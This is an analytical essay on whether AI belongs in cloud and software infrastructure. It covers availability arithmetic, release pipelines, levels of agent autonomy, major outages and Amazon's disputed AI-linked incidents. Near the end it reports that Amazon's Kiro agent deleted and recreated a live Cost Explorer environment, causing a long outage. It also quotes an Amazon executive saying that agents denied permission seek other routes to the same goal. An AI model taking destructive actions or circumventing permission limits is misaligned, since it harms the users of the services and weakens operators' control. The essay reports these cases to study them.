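# The reliability of AI in cloud and software infrastructure, and the case for keeping it out

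## Foundational infrastructure and the ways AI takes part in it

Foundational infrastructure consists of the cloud platforms, operating systems, databases and networks that other software depends on. A cloud platform is a provider's stock of computers, storage and network equipment, which other organisations rent and control over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are the best known. Because banks, hospitals and shops run their programs on the same few systems, a fault in one of them can stop otherwise unrelated services.

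Large language models, programs that generate text and computer code, now write software for this layer, and some companies let them diagnose and repair it while it is in use. Engineers disagree about whether this is wise. Much of the disagreement is about how often AI breaks such systems, compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, and how much of the damage existing safeguards stop.

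### What one request depends on

In a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping live systems running), Google follows a request to an imaginary website that searches Shakespeare's works for a word. An online shop's checkout or a bank's balance page works in much the same way.

Computers on a network reach each other by numeric address, so the user's browser first looks up the name shakespeare.google.com in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Google's DNS server consults a load balancer, a program that tracks how busy each site is, and returns the address of a front-end server. The browser connects to that server, which identifies the application the request is for, consults the load balancer again and forwards the request. The application consults it a third time to find a free back-end server, which reads the answer from a database.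 Google writes that a failing load balancer "would wreak havoc". The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds.

A cluster manager runs beneath the application and assigns work to machines. Google's cluster manager, Borg, starts each program, monitors it and restarts it if it malfunctions, possibly on another machine. Thousands of machines fail in a single cluster in a typical year, so programs move between machines, and a second, internal name lookup tracks where each one is.

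The request depends on earlier work by the cloud's control plane, which configures and directs the machines doing the work, but does not pass through the control plane itself. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* uses the example of launching a virtual machine (a rented share of a physical computer). The control plane finds a host with free capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds security rules. The data plane does the everyday work, such as reading from the disk or answering a DNS query.

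Control planes have more components than data planes, so AWS expects them to fail more often and designs for it. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a data plane keeps its existing state when the control plane fails, so running websites can stay up even if customers cannot launch anything new. This design helps much less when a working control plane carries out a bad instruction, which an AI agent with access to a cloud account can issue.

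### How a change reaches production

Engineers call the live systems that users depend on "production", as opposed to test copies. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) lists new releases among the most common causes of outages, and Google's reliability engineers assume that any release may contain a bug.

In a 2020 article that AWS (2021) attached to its comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS engineer Clare Liguori described how a change reaches customers. Application code, operating-system patches and configuration (the settings that a running program reads) all go through an automated pipeline. Configuration is included because a bad setting can do as much harm as bad code. A member of the team that owns the service must approve each change before it joins the main copy of the code, and normally nobody looks at it again after that. The reviewer checks that the change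 is correct, that it has enough tests and that the team could safely undo it.

The pipeline then builds the program and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of it using stand-ins for whatever they connect to. Integration tests follow in test environments, where they make real calls to running systems. The change enters production only after these tests, through a staged rollout in which it goes to a small part of the system first and spreads only if nothing breaks. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the partial, time-limited release and its evaluation "canarying".

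At AWS, the first stage is typically a single machine or container that serves at most ten percent of the requests in its area. The change then goes to one quiet region, then a busy one, then successive groups of regions. The pipeline monitors the change for at least an hour after the single machine, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours or more after each later group before continuing. If too many errors or slow responses trigger an alarm, the pipeline returns the system to its state before the change (a rollback), often before the on-call engineer has started investigating. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

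Once a change is approved, automation deploys it without further human involvement, and this needs no language model. Machines have changed live systems unattended for years, following rules that engineers wrote in advance, so the dispute over AI is narrower than whether machines may do this at all. Deploying in slow stages limits the blast radius, meaning how many systems and users one change can harm. AWS can speed up an urgent fix, but only after its most experienced engineers have examined it. A command that a person or an agent issues directly to a live system may skip the whole procedure.

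### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time for which a service works. It equals MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair, so a service can raise its availability by failing less often or recovering faster. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives 99.99% as the usual target at Google, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year (0.01% of 525,600 minutes).

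A service that needs several parts at once is up only when all of them are. If the parts fail independently, their availabilities multiply, which is the formula in AWS's *Availability with dependencies*:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

If a system needs all 20 of its parts, and each part fails independently and is available 99.99% of the time, the system is available about 99.8% of the time (0.9999²⁰). That is about 17.5 hours of downtime a year, compared with 53 minutes for any one part.

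AWS warns that such a result gives only a rough order of magnitude, partly because dependencies often do better than their stated targets. The calculation also assumes that parts fail independently, which they don't, and the direction of the resulting error depends on the design. Where a service needs all 20 parts, overlapping failures reduce the total downtime. If all 20 always went down together, the service would lose 53 minutes a year, the same as a single part. Where the parts are spare copies of one another, overlapping failures remove the benefit of having spares. Treynor and colleagues give the example of three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time. If the copies failed independently, the data would be available 99.9999999% of the time, which is a thirtieth of a second of downtime a year. They add that real failures always correlate to some degree, so the true availability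 is far lower. A single bad change that reaches all three copies can take them down together, so an agent able to reach every copy at once is a bigger risk than its error rate alone would suggest.

Google's rule of thumb is that each critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. Treynor and colleagues give the example of a service with a 99.99% target, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and five dependencies at 99.999%. The dependencies use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. The example assumes one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the system. Together these equal 1.6 complete outages, so each outage can last about 17 minutes. Detection takes two of those minutes and getting an engineer to start investigating takes five, which leaves ten for the repair.

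Those ten minutes are a large part of the case for letting software act without waiting for a person, but that software need not be AI. A fixed rule can be just as quick if someone foresaw the failure. Malesevic and Heiser accept in *AI in SRE*, a post about Google's practice, that AI need not replace operations that conventional automation already handles well. The choice is harder for failures that nobody wrote a rule for.

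### Coding agents and the four levels of delegation

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and call services, using the result of each step to choose the next. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues divide the cloud work open to such agents into provisioning (creating machines and networks), updates and monitoring. An agent can use the same interfaces as an engineer: programming libraries, the command line, files that describe the desired system, or the provider's web pages. Some updates are more drastic than they look, such as switching a virtual machine from Azure's "standard" type to its "spot" type, which requires destroying the machine and creating another.

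*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so a developer could restrict a very capable model to giving advice. For infrastructure, four levels of delegation cover the practical range: advising, writing code for review, acting with approval, and acting alone.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows the differences with the example of a payment service whose new release keeps objects in memory without any limit. Memory fills up and payments slow down. The checkout page then retries its calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the service may help for a while, but rolling back the release removes the cause.

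| Level of delegation | What the AI does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reads logs and recent changes, names the release as the likely cause, recommends a rollback | Checks the diagnosis and performs the rollback |
| Write code for review | Writes a patch that limits what the service keeps in memory | Reviews the patch and sends it through the normal pipeline |
| Act with approval | Prepares a rollback of the live service, waits, and executes it after approval | Approves or refuses |
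| Act alone | Rolls back the live service, checks that it has recovered, reports | Reads the report |

A patch proposed by AI goes through tests and a staged rollout like any other change, but a rollback that an AI agent carries out itself takes effect on the live service within minutes, which makes it both attractive and dangerous. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar main distinction, between the authority to propose a change and the authority to execute it.

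Microsoft already sells both acting levels in its Azure SRE Agent. *Run Modes*, part of the agent's documentation, illustrates them with a restart. In Review mode, the agent reports that a service is short of memory, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for an administrator. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but Autonomous is the default for an incident response plan. Approval is separate from permission, which determines what resources the agent can reach. That reach is potentially wide, since the agent can run any action available through Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

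Google combines the levels. In *AI in SRE*, a longer white paper with the same title as the post, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent that responds first to alerts. It handles minor incidents alone but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Google does not let it run repairs directly, because an AI's speed and scale can let it cause far more widespread damage than a human operator. A separate safety layer does a trial run of each plan, checks for conflicting actions and passes the plan to a person if the risk looks high. Engineers can also pause every agent at once. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) describes the end point of this approach, in which limits on authority and automatic rollback replace approval, and the human's role is to audit.

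### Three strengths of the exclusion thesis

The exclusion thesis is that AI does not belong in foundational infrastructure. Its strongest form, the code ban, prohibits AI-written code in core systems. A weaker form, the action ban, permits AI-written code that has passed the usual checks but prohibits AI from acting on live core systems. The weakest form, the approval rule, permits AI to act on those systems only when a person has approved the action. All three allow AI to give advice. The code ban does not strictly include the other two, since an operating-system project could refuse AI-written patches while a company that runs the system lets an AI agent restart its servers.

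The reliability case for the code ban depends on how AI-written code compares with human-written code that does the same job and has passed the same checks. A natural measure is the change failure rate, the share of changes to a live system that cause a failure needing repair. This rate excludes faults that reviewers, tests or formal verification (a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification) catch before a change goes live. The number of changes also matters, because if AI halved the failure rate but quadrupled the number of changes, failures would double. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect code volume to grow four- to tenfold and concede that line-by-line review at that scale leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. Some supporters of a ban have other concerns, such as who is accountable for the code, which a lower failure rate would not resolve.

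The useful evidence on the action ban comes from live operation and shows whether services recover sooner when an agent acts, and what new damage the agent does. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on five levels: a design alone (E0), benchmarks (E1), replays of past incidents (E2), deployments or user studies (E3), and controlled comparisons of outcomes in production (E4). An E3 result establishes that people use a system, but not that it helps. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 only advised and six could investigate but change nothing. The other two could change a running system, but neither had E4 evidence. One was supported by a user study of 20 engineers and the other by benchmark results. The only E4 result they found was for Narya, an older system that takes a narrow set of preventive measures for virtual machines and doesn't use a language model.

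Google's figures have a similar gap. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-generated hypotheses about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10% in controlled tests. This is good evidence for using AI to give advice, which no version of the thesis forbids. They also report that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they give no comparable figure for its repairs. Individual disasters fill the gap only partly, because they show that a kind of failure can happen but not how often it does. Sometimes the cause is also disputed, as with Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026.

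The approval rule depends on the person approving as much as on the agent. A fair test would run the same agent with and without approval, then count the harmful actions that people stopped and the minutes of outage that waiting added. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then setting whatever the team always approves to Autonomous. But the team might always approve because the agent is reliable or because the engineer has stopped reading the proposals. To tell which, the team would have to mix in proposals it knows are bad or check what the approved actions did.

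## Large outages not attributed to AI

The claim that AI makes foundational infrastructure less reliable implies a comparison with infrastructure run only by people and conventional automation. That infrastructure also fails, sometimes on an enormous scale. A fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services for more than 14 hours in October 2025. In November 2026, two faults within two days cut hundreds of millions of people off from their email and grounded flights across the United States. None of the operators attributed these outages to AI.

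### The race that emptied a DNS record

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, as the browser does in Google's Shakespeare example. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which automated systems update whenever hardware fails or AWS adds capacity.

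The automation has two parts. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each DynamoDB address and how much traffic each load balancer should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing the DNS records. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate parts of the region, so that losing one does not stop the updates. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

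Late on 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor passed its check and began applying a plan, but it ran unusually slowly because it had to retry several updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every address. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
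4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. Every numeric address behind DynamoDB's name disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS calls the fault a latent race condition, which is a bug that depends on the order in which separate operations finish and stays hidden until they finish in the wrong order. The spare Enactors were there to make the system more reliable, but this race could not have happened with only one Enactor.

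The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran. An AI agent working under the approval rule could fail in the same way, because an engineer's approval is also a check made at one moment. If the system changes between the approval and the action, a command that was safe when approved can do harm. The remedy for both AI agents and fixed programs is to check again at the moment of acting.

### Twelve more hours of knock-on failures

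The record went empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am. Those 50 minutes were nearly all the downtime that 99.99% availability allows in a year. The outage also disabled some of AWS's internal tools, which engineers got working again by 1:15. They restored the DNS records by 2:25, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes.

Much of the later trouble was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Machines already running stayed healthy, as AWS's static-stability design intends, but customers could not launch new ones. EC2 places new virtual machines only on physical servers with a lease, a time-limited record that a control-plane program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the server. Keeping a lease requires a check every few minutes that depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable.

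When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS describes this as congestive collapse and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and began restarting selected managers at 4:14. All the leases were restored by 5:28, three hours after the original fault ended.

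This was a real failure that nobody had written a rule for, and either side of the argument about AI could cite it. An agent might have found the remedy sooner, or it might have made the queue longer by repeatedly retrying or restarting too much at once. AWS writes that its engineers were careful to avoid causing further problems, which probably slowed them down.

The delayed launches then created a backlog in the system that gives new virtual machines their network settings, so some machines started without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which run automatic health checks, put these machines into service, removed them when the checks failed, and restored them when the next check passed. This overloaded the health-checking system, which triggered an automatic failover (a switch away from equipment that seems to have failed) and removed working capacity from service as well. Engineers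 fixed the connection errors at 9:36 by turning off automatic failover.

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, but an update from Amazon puts the return of all services at 3:01 pm, and engineers were still restoring some data-warehouse systems at 4:05 the next morning. During the outage, people who rang call centres using Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that owners of internet-connected mattresses lost sleep. AWS's own support site switched to another region as planned, but it received invalid data from an account system and locked out legitimate customers.

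AWS's explanation does not involve AI, and the outage is separate from the disputed one involving Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can withdraw during a failover, and to build tests for the lease recovery. In effect, AWS temporarily banned a conventional program from acting, intending to turn it back on with tighter limits on the damage it could do.

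### Exchange Online and the defect from July

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for most of its users. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, about as much downtime as 99.99% availability allows in 27 years. Redmond's own organisation was without email for nearly 18 hours. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. According to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (365Fanatic, 2026), the severity varied by region and by how people connected, so not all of them lost access completely or for the whole period.

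The failure spread to Teams, OneDrive and other Microsoft services, including security and administration tools. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports that hospitals, schools and police departments had to find ways around the outage, and that some doctors could not send patients updates about changes to their medication. Microsoft later admitted that some emails never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

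Microsoft's explanation changed during its investigation. It first blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, whose effects surfaced after a more recent network change. In its preliminary report of 15 November, it traced the failure to a software defect introduced in July. Three days later, Deutscher described two bugs, one that had gone undetected for three months and one that appeared the day before the outage. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) describes a single latent defect in Windows. The defect affected a configuration that Exchange Online uses and was not present in the standard Windows deployment.

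The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to Exchange Online's gateway servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and writes that it would have caused no disruption without the defect. As the load rose, servers stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed traffic.

If high load makes servers fail, moving traffic from failed servers to the remaining ones can make more of them fail. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports a 14% reduction in gateway capacity and that more than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive. If traffic spreads evenly, losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on each of the others (1/0.86), before any traffic arrives from Teams. Losing 80% leaves each remaining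 server with about five times its usual load. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, lists automated failover among the contributing causes, and Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a containment system also failed.

The July update had passed Microsoft's tests. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said the simulated traffic and the hardware in the company's laboratories did not match those in real use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that newer servers were more vulnerable than the ones in the laboratories. A staged rollout would probably not have helped much either. AWS typically completes one within about a week, but this defect stayed dormant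 for more than three months until several conditions coincided.

### Whether AI wrote the faulty code

While it was still restoring service, Microsoft announced that the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a post that Tsai reproduces. This clearly denies that an AI agent caused the outage by acting on the live system. Microsoft did not address who or what wrote the faulty code in the post, which it published before its preliminary report traced the problem to the July update. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in whether AI was involved, because it sells AI agents that operate cloud systems.

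The outage therefore belongs in the baseline as a failure not attributed to AI, though this does not establish that AI had no part in it. The same is true of the AWS outage, because AWS did not explain in its summary how the DNS automation was written. As AI writes more code, this uncertainty will affect more outages. Operators could remove it by recording how each change was produced and publishing that alongside the cause.

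There are also explanations that don't involve AI-written code. Goodwins, a commentator, told Al Jazeera in remarks Tsai quotes that many of the experienced engineers who built Microsoft's systems had left and taken their knowledge with them. Their departure may have let the defect through or slowed the recovery, but Goodwins offered no evidence linking it to this fault.

### The router in Arkansas

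On 13 November, while Microsoft was still recovering, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide. The fault started at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a congressional committee on 1 December that a faulty fibre-optic line and the forced installation of a new router together caused it, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

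King (2026), in *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that the new equipment was misconfigured and sent more data than older, slower systems around the country could handle. Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026) calls the result the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reports that it exposed a dormant weakness in the network. Deutscher counts more than 12,000 cancelled flights, while Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports nearly 20,000. The FAA responded much as AWS had, by halting the installation of new routers.

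The change was small, involving one router at a remote site, but it affected the whole country because systems nationwide received the router's traffic and could not cope with it. A rule that let AI agents work freely on "minor" equipment would need to account for this, since a device's importance is a poor guide to how far its faults can spread.

### The claim that AI forces faster patching

In the same week, United Airlines lost several pilot applications for 30 minutes, Apple reported a technical problem, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. On 17 November Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that officials had examined the outages and ruled out cyberattacks. According to Deutscher, Clayton attributed the outages to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before.

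Deutscher connects this to AI. Advanced models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, so administrators have to install patches more often and with less time to prepare, which increases the risk of human error. Prince Kohli told Deutscher that companies deploy fixes quickly, "often without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems". Kohli runs a software-testing company that sells a remedy for this problem, but he may still be right.

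The first part of the argument has good support. In July 2026 Microsoft released 575 patches on a single day, 63 of them for flaws it considered critical. *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless*, by the security company Sophos, attributes the volume to an "AI deluge". Delaying the patches to test them properly is risky too. Sophos lists 44 of the flaws as likely to be exploited within 30 days, and attackers were already using two of them.

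The last part of the argument, that hurried patches caused these outages, has much less behind it:

| Outage | Explanation so far | Traced to a hurried patch? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Race condition in DNS automation | No |
| Exchange Online, 12 November 2026 | Defect from a July update, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak use | No |
| FAA, 13 November 2026 | Faulty fibre line and a misconfigured new router | No |
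| United Airlines and Apple, November 2026 | Technical problems | Not established |
| NSA internal network, 17 November 2026 | Technical problem of unspecified cause | Not established |

The Exchange Online outage comes closest. The defect arrived in a July update that headlines call a "fix", the same month Microsoft released its 575 patches. But the defect was absent from the standard Windows deployment, so it probably did not come from the patches Microsoft sent customers. Microsoft also says its tests missed the defect because they were unrepresentative, so running them longer with the same traffic and hardware might not have revealed it. This assessment would change if Microsoft disclosed that the update was an urgent security fix and that it had shortened the tests to release it sooner.

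Clayton's explanation does not fit the public evidence on the two largest failures of that week, and nobody has publicly traced any of the other outages to a patch, though he may have information about those that the public lacks. A proper test would compare how often urgent security patches and routine changes fail at the same company. It would also need to record how long each patch was tested, since a large number of patches does not by itself show that anyone rushed them.

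### What the baseline does to the argument about AI

Conventional automation and changes made by people already cause failures that affect whole countries, so a very large outage involving AI would not by itself show that AI is worse. Showing that would require comparing change failure rates, which cannot be calculated from the AWS and Microsoft outages. AWS does not give the number of plans its Enactors applied safely before October 2025, and according to its list of outage summaries, it commits to publishing them only for events with broad and significant impact. If conventional automation has carried out vastly more operations than AI agents have, a handful of AI failures could still mean a higher failure rate.

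Faster patching could plausibly cause outages even in systems that no AI ever touches, though nobody has shown that it caused these ones. A bank that adopted the code ban, the action ban and the approval rule would still have to install patches for flaws that someone else's AI discovered. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. A company that went from 100 patches a month to 500 would go from about one outage every ten months to one every two months. If haste also doubled the failure rate, it would have about one a month.

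The number of outages that need several conditions to coincide could grow even faster. Ten changes in the same week can interact in 45 pairs, and 20 changes in 190, so doubling the changes roughly quadruples the pairs that someone would have to consider. Most pairs are harmless, and some of the patches will remove faults that would have caused outages, so the total number of outages could rise or fall.

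This makes it harder to judge AI by whether outages have become more common since companies adopted it. A rise could come from AI-written code, from agents acting on live systems, or from people hurrying to fix flaws that AI has found. Only the first two would support keeping AI out of a company's own infrastructure. Comparing companies that use AI in their systems with companies that do not would help separate these causes, provided both groups faced the same surge in patches.

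## Amazon's disputed outages of 2025 and 2026

Amazon accepts that AI tools played some part in two recent failures, one at AWS in December 2025 and one in its online shop in March 2026, but denies that AI caused either. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources and internal documents, has reported a larger role for AI. Amazon and the newspaper agree on more of the facts than the headlines suggest, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as a cause.

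### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, uses internally and sells to customers. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

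An environment is the set of machines, settings and data that a program runs on. Engineers routinely delete and recreate test environments, because a fresh copy can be easier to trust than a repaired one. If they do this to a live service, users lose access until the new copy works. An ordinary rollback can't restore a deleted environment, because it puts an earlier version of a program back into an environment that still exists.

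According to the Financial Times, this was possible because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and because the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

Amazon replied in a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, that the cause was user error, specifically a "misconfigured role". An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with none.

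Amazon also stressed that the event was small, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. An AWS statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* placed it in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's mainland China operation. Both accounts could be right if a single region served the tool to customers in the two regions. Either way, the failure lasted nearly as long as the AWS outage of October 2025 but did a tiny fraction of the damage.

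In its post, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access role instead. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so their motives are hard to judge. But Amazon has confirmed most of the story, including that an AI tool was involved, that the engineer's permissions were too broad and that it introduced mandatory peer review afterwards.

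### The second event

The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to GeekWire, it had already acknowledged a second incident to the Financial Times, saying only that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company had it. Too little is public about what Q Developer did for the case to count as evidence for or against AI.

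### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop had several outages in the first week of March 2026. The longest lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). Amazon attributed that outage to a software deployment.

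On 10 March, the company's retail engineers met to discuss the failures. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, as a contributing factor. It did not identify the incidents.

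Someone reportedly removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Fortune (2026) attributes this report to CNBC, while Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes it to the Financial Times. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing conclusion, or someone may have checked the incidents and found that it was wrong.

In a second blog post, Amazon wrote that only one of the outages discussed at the meeting involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also wrote that none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS.

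The briefing note and the blog post may both be accurate, because they cover different periods. Amazon's denial concerns a few outages within about a week. The note described a trend over months, going back to the third quarter of 2025 according to Roytburg. Even if Amazon is right about every outage in that week, AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier ones. To settle this, Amazon would have to publish a list of the incidents behind the trend, with the origin of each change.

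Internal Amazon documents described by Business Insider reportedly put the losses at about 120,000 orders and 1.6 million errors in an outage on 2 March, and 6.3 million orders in another on 5 March (NDTV, 2026). Amazon gave no figures in its post, so these are second-hand and could be wrong. The documents reportedly named Amazon's AI tool Q as one trigger of the 2 March outage, which is probably the one involving the wiki. They blamed the 5 March outage on a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If the figures are roughly right, about 98% of the lost orders came from an outage that the documents did not attribute to AI, which weakens the case against it.

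### The reported sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. It cited the briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's technology. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. In a statement to Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*), it specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change.

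Amazon did reportedly tighten its rules in another way. According to the documents that Business Insider described, Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to record each change in an internal approval tool, pass automated checks based on Amazon's reliability rules and get two people to review the change. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards later, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

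The reset reportedly covered changes to these systems whether or not AI had helped make them. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while making approval stricter for everyone, including engineers who use AI. Another possibility is that Treadwell proposed the senior sign-off and then dropped it.

A rule for all changes has practical advantages over one for AI-assisted changes alone. The narrower rule depends on engineers labelling their work honestly, and the label means little once nearly everyone uses AI. It also would not have applied to the outage of 5 March if, as Amazon maintains, no AI-written code was involved. Labels would still be useful, because without them Amazon cannot compare how often AI-assisted and other changes fail.

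### What would have prevented the December outage

A simple test of whether something caused an outage is to ask whether the outage would have happened without it. For the December outage, the candidate causes are the excess permission, Kiro's choice and the missing second approval.

If the excess permission allowed the deletion, as Amazon's explanation implies, then with a correct role AWS would have refused the command and Cost Explorer would have kept running. However, The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, on agents that become fixated on deleting and recreating a database. When such an agent finds that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. A correct role would therefore probably have prevented this outage, but only if every other route to the deletion was closed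 too.

Even with the faulty role, the outage would not have happened if Kiro had picked a smaller repair, because an excess permission does nothing until someone uses it. Amazon says a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. That is true, but reliability depends on how likely people and agents are to make it. To take made-up numbers, if engineers chose to delete a live environment in one repair out of 10,000 and agents did so in one out of 1,000, the same faulty role would be ten times as likely to lead to a deletion when an agent used it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It did not publish the rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it compared them and found no difference or never measured them.

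A second approval would have prevented the outage if the reviewer had seen the planned deletion and understood that the environment was live. But a reviewer who only approves an engineer's access to production may never see what an agent later does with that access.

Kiro also asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, according to AWS, so the engineer either turned this check off or approved the deletion. AWS has not said which. If the engineer turned the check off, Kiro was acting alone, which the approval rule would have forbidden. If the engineer approved the deletion, the approval rule was already in force and failed. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work without intervention suggests that Kiro acted alone, but it is too general to confirm this.

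### Why "user error" and "AI error" can both be true

Based on the public evidence, removing any one of the three factors would probably have prevented the outage, so "user error" and "AI error" can both be correct explanations. Proving that the role was faulty does not make Kiro's choice less of a cause, because the causes of an outage are not shares that must add up to 100%.

An operator still has good reason to concentrate on the role. Engineers can correct a permission within minutes and trust the correction to hold, whereas nobody can be certain that a language model will never again try to delete something. A correct role also protects against careless people and stolen passwords. These are reasons to fix the role first, but Amazon used them to explain what happened.

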